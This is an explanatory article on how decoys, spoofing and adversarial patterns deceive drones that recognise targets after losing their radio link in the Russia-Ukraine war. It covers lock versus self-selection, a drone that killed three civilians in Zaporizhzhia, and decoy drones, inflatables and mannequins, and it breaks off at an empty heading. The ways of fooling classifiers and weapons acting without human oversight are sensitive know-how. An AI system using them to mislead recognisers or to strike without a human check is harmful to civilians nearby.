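# Decoys, spoofing and adversarial deception against weapons that recognise targets without a human link

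## How a weapon picks a target after its radio link is gone

Onboard target recognition is software on a weapon that detects an object in sensor data, usually video, and assigns it to a category from its training, such as "truck" or "tank". It has spread in the war between Russia and Ukraine mainly because of jamming. Both armies broadcast radio noise along the front to cut enemy drones off from their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack alone gets around this. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group in Washington, both countries have worked on such drones since at least mid-2023, and Ukraine did so because its drones kept losing the signal before reaching their targets.

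The connection that jamming cuts does more than steer the drone. Through it a person can see what the weapon sees and confirm, redirect or abort the attack. This two-way connection is the link, and a weapon operates unsupervised when nobody is able to confirm or abort. (Machine-learning researchers use "unsupervised" for something unrelated, training without labels.)

Armies used dummy tanks and false signals long before they had drones, and an enemy has a new reason to use them when it knows that software alone will identify targets. People who study these weapons disagree about how much the radio link protected against such deception, and so about how much protection an army loses when the link is gone.

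### From launch to strike

In an attack, the weapon navigates to an area, detects an object, classifies it, locks on, tracks it and strikes. A radio link can contribute to each step.

A drone must first reach the target area, because its software can only recognise what its camera can see. Where jamming blocks satellite positioning, some drones navigate by matching camera images against stored satellite maps, Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider, as relayed by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. Zhluktenko is a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* likewise describes drones that spot landmarks on the way to their targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that such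 navigation makes a successful strike three to four times as likely. With no pilot watching the video to notice that the drone has drifted over the wrong town, small errors go uncorrected. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, picks up an error on the way and ends up a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

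Detection means finding a region of the image that contains something of interest. CSIS reported that the range at which drones can do this had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. While the link works, an operator sees the same image and may catch an object that the software missed.

Next the software classifies what it has found. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that a computer compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and steers towards the match, without understanding the situation as an operator would. This simplifies a little, because a trained classifier has usually reduced thousands of images to a large set of numbers. For each new image, it returns the category that fits best, with a score. It can return a high confidence score for an object quite unlike anything in its training. A person's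 second look helps most at this step, since a person can ask why a tank would be standing alone in an open field. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, made a similar point about sea drones in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), saying that their antennas help operators steer and let them view video to classify targets.

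Locking on selects one object, and tracking follows it from frame to frame while both it and the weapon move. A working link lets the operator release the lock if a truck turns out to be an ambulance, or move the lock to something else. At the strike, the link gives the operator a last chance to abort and sends back video. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or footage, which makes it very hard to check whether an attack was lawful. The lack of records also makes it hard for the army that launched the weapon to find out that something had fooled the weapon.

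### Lock or selection

The term "AI targeting" is used for two different arrangements. In an operator-designated lock, a person picks the specific target and the software keeps following it, even if the link drops. In onboard target selection, operators send the weapon to an area and the weapon chooses an object that matches a category it was trained to recognise.

In the first kind, according to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot clicks on an object on the screen, perhaps a soldier or a bunker, while the video still works, and the drone keeps flying at that object after the connection falters. The newspaper likened the software to predictive focus tracking, which keeps a camera sharp on a moving subject. The pilot is needed only once, to identify the target. The software then finds the object in each new frame by matching how it looked in the previous one, which it can do without recognising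 what kind of object it is.

Once the radio link is gone, the weapon has to select a target with nobody watching. Whoever launched it chose a category of target and a place, possibly well before the weapon encountered any actual object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. As Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarised it, the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is close to the ICRC's definition and covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

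The Hornet, a strike drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, shows how a lock works in practice. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes it from Russian studies of wreckage and from open reports. The drone weighs about 15 kilograms at take-off and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Its software labels objects on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which to attack. The lock usually happens 300 to 500 metres from the target. At the Hornet's top diving speed of 200 kilometres an hour, that leaves five to nine seconds, so the operator would have little time to reconsider even with a perfect link.

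The link is often imperfect, and an attack can break it even without jamming. The Hornet can communicate with its operator through an onboard Starlink terminal, but Zhluktenko said that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes make the antenna lose the satellite. The target lock then guides the drone the rest of the way.

Shumlianskyi noted reports of the Hornet missing when its automatic dive failed to account for small obstacles, and of cases in which it changed its target and attacked infantry. He took the attacks on infantry as a sign that infantry may be on its list of priority targets. An operator could also have re-aimed the drone by hand, and his account doesn't establish which happened. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), written for the defence publisher Janes, credits the drone with "autonomous detection, tracking, and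 engagement", but a drone that can do all three might still have a person choosing its targets.

Designers have made different choices about what a weapon does when its link fails. The Blaze, an interceptor drone from the Latvian firm Origin Robotics, destroys itself if it loses the connection, according to Dnes.bg. Target lock doesn't help a drone that loses contact before anyone has picked a target. In October 2026, Ukrainian troops lost more than $1 million worth of drones when the video feeds stopped on the way to Russian positions, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, which relayed the account from The New York Times. Ukraine says that in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, some drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected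 their targets. On that account, these drones fall somewhere between locking onto a target a person has picked and selecting their own, because planners had chosen the bases and routes while software handled the last step.

### How common AI guidance had become by 2026

Nearly all the use Ukraine acknowledges is of the first kind. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that its units used more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision. It gave no base figure, but other figures suggest the number of strikes is large. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a bolt-on lock module from $150 and claims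 it multiplies hit rates by two to five.

The ministry's tests, run with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, show what buyers were asking for. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Seven companies took part, with up to three attempts each, and six achieved the two hits needed to pass. This is a fairly low bar, since a system that hits half the time would pass half the time. The ministry's account mentions no decoy or disguised vehicle on the course. The ministry added that a human still decides whether to strike. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* similarly reports Zhluktenko as saying in August that every system then in the field kept significant human involvement, above all in choosing the target.

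There are exceptions on both sides. Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems. In October 2025, the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* described a captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces who examined it, concluded that it could find and attack targets on its own.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

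The clearest reported case of a weapon selecting a target without a radio link came on 6 July 2026. A small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, with about five others, none of them transmitting radio signals. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, 14 kilometres from the front line. Once it was close, its software chose a target, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider reported that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded against the wall, close to people who were sheltering. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

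*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 24 August 2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Their evidence varies in strength. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could reach them. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out that this proves little by itself, because a drone without antennas might simply be flying a programmed route. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a consumer minicomputer that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups from $249. This gave the drone enough computing power to recognise objects, though it could have used that power only for navigation.

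The decisive piece was the software. Nobody had encrypted the module, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code that specified what the drone's makers had trained it to attack, propane tanks included. (Code that anyone can read off a wreck is also a gift to a would-be deceiver.)

The evidence seems good enough to treat the case as probable, and no other public case is as well documented. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but the photographs were of two drones that had survived largely intact, and the reading of the code comes from one side in a war. The many later reports, such as Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, retell the same investigation without adding another. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting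 with autonomous AI. She also said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she added the condition that the findings hold up.

None of these accounts reports deception or a recognition error. As far as anyone has established, the drone was heading for the kind of object its makers had trained it to hit, and local air-defence officials say Russia has deliberately aimed such drones at petrol stations. Three people died because of where the target stood and how the drone flew. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Its makers therefore trained it at least partly on simulated scenes, and real streets may differ from those in important ways.

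From the ground, a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link can look identical to one that is following a target its pilot chose. The two can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice, which is awkward for the governments due to discuss a treaty in Geneva in November.

### False strikes and missed targets

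A recogniser can match something that isn't the intended kind of target, which leads to a false strike, or fail to match something that is, which leaves a missed target.

| What is really there | Software finds a match | Software finds no match |
|---|---|---|
| The intended kind of target | Intended strike | Missed target |
| Anything else | False strike | Weapon correctly passes it by |

The weapon's makers decide how high the classifier's score must be before the weapon attacks. Raising that threshold prevents some false strikes but makes the weapon overlook more real targets. With a radio link, they can set the threshold low and leave a person to reject the bad matches, which is roughly how the Hornet's on-screen prompts work. Without a link, the threshold alone has to screen out bad matches.

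The share of attacks that hit the wrong target also depends on where the weapon searches. Suppose the software matches 90 of every 100 real tanks and wrongly matches 5 of every 100 other objects, and the weapon attacks the first match it finds. In an area where one object in ten is a tank, it attacks the wrong thing one time in three. Where half the objects are tanks, it does so about one time in nineteen. The person who picks the area therefore still has a large effect on whether the weapon attacks a real tank, even if that person never sees the target. An enemy can make a well-chosen area unreliable by filling it with things that the software takes for tanks, without tampering with the software.

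Deceivers have four main ways to make a weapon strike the wrong object or miss a real target. A decoy, such as a dummy tank, is an object made to be mistaken for a real target, and it draws false strikes. Copied signatures extend this to other sensors. A signature is how an object appears in visible light, heat, radar or radio emissions, and a worthless object can be given the heat of an engine or the radar echo of an aircraft. Spoofing sends false satellite signals that a navigation receiver accepts as real, so the weapon searches the wrong place. Jamming only drowns out the real signals. An adversarial pattern is a surface pattern, usually found by optimisation, that causes a trained model to misidentify or miss an object. It can hide a real tank or make something harmless register as a target.

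## Three views on what the lost link removes

All sides in this debate accept that an enemy can fool recognition software, but they disagree about how much the person at the other end of the link did to prevent it. Some academics who study autonomous weapons regard that person as the only real safeguard. Many Ukrainians who build and fly drones reply that jamming often cuts the person off anyway, and that without software the drone would then miss. The ICRC and some engineers emphasise the limits commanders set before launch on which kinds of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Several people hold parts of more than one view, and few of them were discussing decoys in particular.

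### The person as the only independent check

People and classifiers make different mistakes. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) describe experiments in which slight changes to a picture made image-recognition software take a school bus for an ostrich, or a turtle for a rifle. They point out that no human operator would confuse a bus with an ostrich because of such small changes. In another experiment, researchers needed only a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to alter the light on a stop sign in a way people would hardly notice, and an AI system read it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

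This makes the operator an independent check, a second judgement that does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Amoroso and colleagues call the operator a "fail-safe", a role that doesn't require people to be better than software at recognising tanks. They argue that even if autonomous weapons came to outperform careful soldiers on average, the weapons could still make disastrous errors in unfamiliar situations, and a person might prevent those. Average performance is also a poor guide to safety when an enemy is looking for the cases in which the software fails.

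A person can check a sensor's report against knowledge from other sources. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear launch to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellite sensors had in fact picked up sunlight glinting on clouds. A drone operator who has heard that the enemy is putting out dummy tanks can use that knowledge in the same way. Without the link, the operator may still know about the dummies but can't act on that knowledge.

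A Ukrainian test in 2024 shows how late operators could learn of a mistake. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no video feed or other connection. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the team learned the result only by sending more drones to look, and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If the Russians had put out mannequins and the drones had hit those instead, the team would have found out just as late. Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that his company has not repeated the trial.

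Much of what Ukrainians say about their own practice supports keeping a person involved. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes drones that could find and strike a target by themselves, but whose users don't allow it because the software still makes too many mistakes and false positives. The people in charge want someone able to step in and stop the strike. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Her company uses both "man-in-the-loop" control, in which a person takes part in the critical decision, and "man-on-the-loop" control, in which the system acts by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. When the link is lost, the operator can no longer watch or intervene, and the only human decisions left are those already made.

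The written rules are less clear than the practice. UNITED24 Media reported that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages. But it also reported that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Some units keep people in control for reasons unrelated to deception. DroneXL (2026) reported that the K2 Brigade keeps operators in charge of its armed ground robots on ethical grounds, though the technology doesn't require it.

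Amoroso and colleagues concede a weakness in their argument. Even when software only advises an operator, an enemy can attack the software to feed the operator false information. They cite an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still classified it correctly, but its explanation now pointed only to the cloudy sky in the background. So operators are an independent check only when they judge the scene themselves instead of relying on the software's label.

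### The link as a weak check

Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that operators judge for themselves. He told UNITED24 Media that the case for a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI. He said an operator who agrees with the AI and is right pleases everyone, while one who disagrees and is right changes nothing. Hoskins was describing a scenario, without data, but some descriptions of the work fit it. Euromaidan Press, an English-language Ukrainian news site, wrote that the job of a Hornet operator is "just to approve the targets the Hornet designates". One person may also have to oversee several drones at once.

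A working link doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either. In January 2026 a Russian drone hit a mock-up F-16, according to open-source analysts cited in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video*.

Soldiers make a more practical argument. A soldier in Ukraine's 58th brigade, call sign Mex, hit a tank with a drone that could lock onto the image of its target. Without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it", he said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. Zhluktenko likewise called target lock quite useful, El HuffPost reported, because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Since soldiers rarely have a perfect link, their realistic alternative to a drone that finishes its attack alone is one that fails or one that a pilot steers without a picture.

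Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, takes the argument furthest. He told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, that a fully autonomous drone "will be like a grenade", a precise weapon that any soldier with basic skills could use under heavy jamming. The comparison is good in that nobody can call back a grenade, and armies accept this because the thrower chooses where it goes. But it fails when an enemy uses deception, which can't redirect a grenade but might redirect a drone that searches for its own target.

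His company is more cautious about the near future than the comparison suggests. It expects AI to reduce operators' workload over the next two or three years without replacing them, and to carry out some standardised missions alone within five to ten years. According to DroneXL, a person still selects the target for its current attack drones. The company's claimed hit rate of about 80 per cent therefore applies to targets that are already locked, and doesn't show how often software would pick the right one.

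Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what is at stake in the argument about jamming. Suppose drones searching for tanks come across 100 decoys and the software accepts 60 of them as tanks. A careful operator, looking afresh, rejects 70 per cent of those 60. Suppose also that jamming cuts the link in six attacks out of ten.

| Arrangement | Decoys struck, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No operator, or one who approves whatever the software flags | 60 |
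| Careful operator, link always works | 18 |
| Careful operator, link often cut, weapon carries on alone | 43 |
| Careful operator, link often cut, weapon aborts without it | 7 |

If a jammed weapon carries on alone, it loses most of the benefit of a careful operator. Aborting keeps the operator's check, but the army then also gives up six in ten of its attacks on real tanks. Soldiers who complain about jamming are complaining about those lost attacks, which the table leaves out. Whether they are right to accept more false strikes in exchange for more hits depends on what is near the decoys.

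The case from jamming is strongest for an operator-designated lock, because a person has looked at the object before the link fails, and weaker for onboard target selection, where no person has. In practice the same drone may do both. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described one such drone in March, the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. It can pick out one target from a whole base, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot.

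### Limits set before launch

Even if nobody can correct the weapon in flight, the people who train and launch it can still restrict its targets. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that AI targeting lists must stay tightly constrained. He said a detector that has learned to find military buses should not also pick out school buses. A classifier learns by associating colours, textures and patterns with labels, so carelessly chosen training pictures may produce a much wider category than intended.

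A narrow target category can exclude real targets. In Russian-occupied Ukraine, forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious cues for a detector. One that relied on them would ignore a white delivery lorry, but it might also miss a military truck painted with the zebra stripes that Russian units had begun to use. De Cubber expected the stripes to reduce a detector's performance if its training pictures did not include them. Widening the category to catch the striped trucks would make it more likely to include civilian trucks, so an enemy gains something from either choice.

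Narrow target lists also do little against a good decoy, since a convincing dummy tank matches the category "tank" however strictly it is defined. Limits on area and time matter more here. If the weapon may search only an empty stretch of front line for ten minutes, a decoy wastes the weapon but probably hurts nobody. Kokhanovskyy's team relied almost entirely on such a limit. He said of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed," so only the choice of place and time protected anyone else.

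An enemy can also attack the limits, for instance by spoofing the weapon into leaving its area. A short time limit is harder to defeat because it restricts how far the weapon can stray even if its makers were wrong about everything else. Amoroso and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a system its users understand and can predict may abruptly become unpredictable when someone manipulates its inputs. Tests before launch would then be a reliable guide to the weapon's behaviour only until the enemy interferes with it.

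Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. A weapon with no link can meet the other restrictions but not this last one, at least once it is out of its operator's reach, so the ICRC does not treat advance limits as a replacement for the link.

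Governments have not settled the matter. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva gave experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the ICRC called this a missed opportunity and repeated its proposals.

### Four questions on which the views part

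It is unclear how readily an enemy can deceive recognisers in the field. The school bus and stop sign examples come from experiments, and much of the evidence from the war shows only that people are attempting deception. In November 2026 Russian forces were placing uniformed mannequins beside dummy machine guns on pickup trucks, and in small shelters along supply roads. The likely targets were American-made Hornet-2 drones with machine vision, according to *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ*, a Ukrainian-language report from the agency UNN (УНН), which added that there was no reliable data on whether the trick worked. If such tricks rarely succeed, losing the link matters much less for deception, whatever its other effects.

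How often a person would catch the deception probably depends on whether it is a trick aimed only at classifiers or a dummy built to fool people as well. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the striped paint. Hoskins expects the human to defer to the machine. Both could be right, since noticing stripes on a truck is easier than overruling software that has flagged a plausible tank a few seconds before impact.

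It is unclear whether onboard defences can replace the person's judgement. Humphreys thought that any single paint scheme would be useful only briefly, because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint. A spokesman for Brave1 said, without giving specifics, that the Ukrainians were continuously adapting. Amoroso and colleagues held in 2022 that no software patch could prevent manipulated inputs, because the weakness is inherent in deep learning. If that is still true, developers would need another source for the second judgement that the person provided, perhaps a different kind of sensor.

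The harm from a successful deception depends on what the drone hits and what it misses. A Hornet costs a reported $6,000, so the army that launched it loses little if it hits a mannequin on an empty road. The same mistake beside a house could kill the people inside, who had no part in the launch or the deception. Missing a real target can also lead to harm, since a truck that gets through may carry the shells for the next attack. People's intuitions about grenades, school buses and empty roads differ partly because each example makes a different assumption about who is nearby.

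## Decoys and copied signatures

A dummy tank only has to produce the reading that a real tank would produce in the sensors the weapon carries, and a small drone may carry only one. A camera records shape and colour, a thermal imager records differences in heat, a radar records the echo of its own radio waves, and a radio seeker picks up transmissions. Plywood in the shape of a tank can pass for one on camera but look as cold as the surrounding field in a thermal image. Decoy makers therefore sell shape, heat, radar echo and radio emissions more or less as separate features, and buyers pay for the ones they expect the enemy to measure.

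### Shape, heat, echo and emissions

Paint alone can imitate the shape of an aircraft seen from above. In 2023, satellite pictures of Russia's Engels air base showed the outlines of Tu-95 bombers with almost no height. The American site The Warzone thought they were most likely painted on to mislead Ukrainian drones, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. By January 2024, Brady Africk, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, was finding such silhouettes at almost every Russian airfield within reach of Ukrainian drones, according to RBC-Ukraine. A painted bomber is suited to deceiving a camera that looks straight down from a satellite or a high-flying drone. On a low approach, the missing height would reveal the deception. Nobody appears to have published a test of how recognition software classifies a painted aircraft.

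A decoy that already has the right shape can copy a target's heat signature if a heat source is added. Gauss, a Chinese maker of inflatables, ran an advertisement in which a saleswoman described a customer who ordered 500 tank-shaped products and then wanted heating pads and metallic paint. The Telegraph found the advertisement, and the Polish portal Interia retold the story in *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę*. Heating pads would work against the thermal cameras on some drones, and the metallic paint is presumably meant to deceive radar.

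Aircraft have long used flares, a cruder kind of heat decoy, against heat-seeking missiles. Chinese researchers reported that their recognition model could tell engine heat from flares with an accuracy above 90 per cent, according to TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* (August 2026). The targets were simulated, so the figure is only weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real missile chasing a real aircraft.

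A decoy needs a reflector to copy a radar echo. Russia's Parodiya drone carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses radar waves and sends them back where they came from, so the small, flimsy aircraft returns the echo of a much bigger one. Covert Shores' *Deceptively Simple* describes a Ukrainian counterpart made of plastic pipe, with crude wings and a small electric motor. Radar waves pass through the plastic to a reflector inside. The drone falls when its battery runs out. These decoys are meant to deceive the ground radars that direct air defences, and the missiles and crews that depend on them. Researchers have also studied how metal reflectors affect software that recognises targets in radar images, but *SAIPAS* (2025) did so in simulation.

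In December 2026 the Ukrainian company Clarum Electronic Systems unveiled Mockingbird, which records intercepted radio signals and replays them, so that an empty field can give off the signals of a radar, a command post or a column of vehicles. It is best suited to deceiving reconnaissance aircraft that locate units by their transmissions, but in principle a missile that homes on a radar could follow the same false signal. Clarum reports combat tests in Ukraine, but according to TechRadar's *Make them see what isn't there*, it has not named the radar it imitated or published independent measurements.

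Replaying a recorded signal is an obvious way to fool software of this kind. Many radio detectors compare a signal with a library of known signatures, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize* explains. A faithful copy should match its library entry about as well as the original does, but a poor imitation would probably match nothing, and the detector would either miss it or flag it as unknown.

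A weapon that finds several matches for its target also needs a rule for choosing among them. Some anti-ship missiles pick the nearest target and some the furthest, and they may weigh radar echo, radar emissions and heat separately or together, according to *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018). A captain may need several decoys to divert one missile, or may divert several missiles with one decoy. A new decoy may also divert one missile but cause a second, which had been heading for a different decoy, to hit the ship. Similarly, a dummy beside a supply road protects a lorry only if the weapon's rule selects the dummy over the lorry.

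### Unarmed drones in Russian strike waves

Russia launches thousands of decoy drones every month. The plan dates from late 2022 and was codenamed Operation False Target, a person familiar with Russian drone production told the Associated Press. Russia would send armed drones along with dozens of unarmed ones, some stuffed with rags or foam. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, which carried the AP investigation in November 2024, quoted a Ukrainian air force spokesman, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, who said Ukrainian forces see "just a point on the radar". A soldier who shoots the drones down with portable missiles said his crew can't tell them apart by eye either, because the differences are inside, and learns which kind it hit only after the drone has fallen.

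That makes the decoys hard to count. In late 2024 the same source and Serhiy Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian electronics expert, both put them at more than half of all launches. In early 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that armed Shaheds made up only about a third of launches, which implies a still higher share of decoys, but it called the number "extremely uncertain". *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives 5,131 launches for that month, 3,065 of them strike drones, which leaves 40 per cent as decoys. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung calculated 38 per cent from the same total. By May 2026 the open-source analyst Clément Molin estimated 30 to 40 per cent, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026). The share seems to have fallen since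 2024, though some of the fall may come from better sorting of wreckage.

Russia's most common decoy, a foam drone called the Gerbera, is worth using because it is cheap. Decoys tend to cost nearly as much as the weapons they imitate, according to Covert Shores, in which case an attacker might as well launch more of the real weapons. A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed-136, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. At the lower Shahed price, forty Gerberas cost about as much as two armed drones.

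Suppose 60 armed drones approach a city whose defenders can shoot down 70 targets. The defenders would stop them all, even if Russia added two more armed drones. If Russia instead adds 40 decoys that the defenders can't tell from armed drones, the 70 shots are spread over 100 targets. On average, 42 armed drones are shot down and 18 get through. These numbers are invented, and real defenders miss. Decoys work by using up shots, so they don't need to survive or to look like anything except a point on a screen.

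The exchange is even more lopsided if the defenders fire expensive missiles. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million, according to a late 2026 essay in War on the Rocks by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, Fog Defence. Even at $500,000, the interceptor costs 200 times as much as a Gerbera. Ukraine has responded by making cheaper interceptors, such as the Sting, a drone that costs about $2,500. Shooting down a Gerbera with a Sting is roughly an even trade in money, but it still takes up a crew's time and attention.

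Russia has since begun using some decoys as weapons. Some Gerberas now carry small attack drones on their backs, according to *P1-SUN interceptors shoot down "Gerberas" carrying FPV drones on board*, a 2026 report from the Ukrainian site Censor.net. In November Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, told the Kyiv Post that Russia had also begun putting mock-up air-to-air missiles on real Shaheds to frighten pilots and draw interceptors towards the drones that looked more dangerous.

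Software trained to dismiss everything shaped like a Gerbera as a decoy would let some warheads through, because some Gerberas now carry them.

None of this measures an effect on onboard target recognition. The decoys are known to confuse only radar operators and missile crews. Some of the interceptor drones that now chase Gerberas use software to highlight targets on the operator's screen and can finish the attack automatically, but there are no public figures on how often they go after unarmed ones. Official results tend to count armed and unarmed drones together. For example, the Ukrainian air force's tally for the night of 10 November 2026, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs or suppresses 130 of 163 Russian drones*, lists Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas with no separate count of decoys.

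### Chinese inflatables

Russia's inflatable tanks and aircraft increasingly come from China. In late 2026 The Telegraph identified Chinese firms supplying copies of Russian tanks, jets, missile launchers and air-defence equipment. Some aircraft replicas reportedly cost a few hundred dollars. Some models imitate heat or radio emissions as well as shape, according to TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*.

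The most widely repeated figure is weak evidence of how much Russia spent on decoys. The investigation found that Russia imported at least $121.8 million of goods from China under the customs category that covers military inflatables. Interia presented roughly that sum as Moscow's spending on decoys, but TechRadar noted that the category also includes camping equipment and sports goods, so military inflatables could be a large or a tiny part of it. Earlier documentation does show Chinese-made replicas in Russian service, so at least some reached the army.

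Most of the evidence on whether inflatable decoys work comes from the companies that sell them. Gauss claims that its products have been tested in combat and copy heat and radio emissions well enough to fool radar systems. Robert Tollast of RUSI said that the technology is simple enough for China to supply large numbers, and that each successful deception makes the enemy waste scarce precision munitions. Nobody has published a trial of these decoys against recognition software, or a count of the drones that have hit them.

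### Mannequins beside the road

Russian troops were setting out dummy soldiers well before drones with machine vision became common. Videos from October 2024 showed uniformed mannequins lined up in woodland, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. They were probably meant to fool pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a person flies by watching live video. Russian soldiers often play dead when such a drone appears. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Keir Giles of the London think tank Chatham House thought mannequins could be an effective way to make pilots doubt whether they were attacking the right thing.

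The roadside mannequins of November 2026 imitate mobile fire groups, the crews on pickup trucks who shoot at drones. The idea that they are meant to deceive AI drones began as a guess by the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published a twelve-second video, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The Ukrainian magazine Focus noted that the original source gave no purpose and that the explanation was the analysts' assumption.

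It is sensible to guess that the Russian mannequins are meant to fool machine vision, which Ukraine's Hornet-2 drones reportedly use. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported that Ukraine had stepped up attacks on Russian supply traffic since the spring, including on the R-280 highway towards Crimea, and had also hit the fire groups guarding it. But the dummies might be for human pilots, as they were in 2024. They might also be there to make a thinly guarded road look defended, in which case they could work even if no drone hit them.

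There is still no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. A useful measurement would compare how often drones hit mannequins with how often they hit real crews on the same roads, and would separate the attacks in which a person had confirmed the target. Russian units know which positions were fake and Ukrainian units know which strikes a person approved, but neither has any reason to publish. A video of a drone flying into a dummy would not show whether software had been fooled, since a pilot may have chosen the target.

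### What a ground decoy has to earn back

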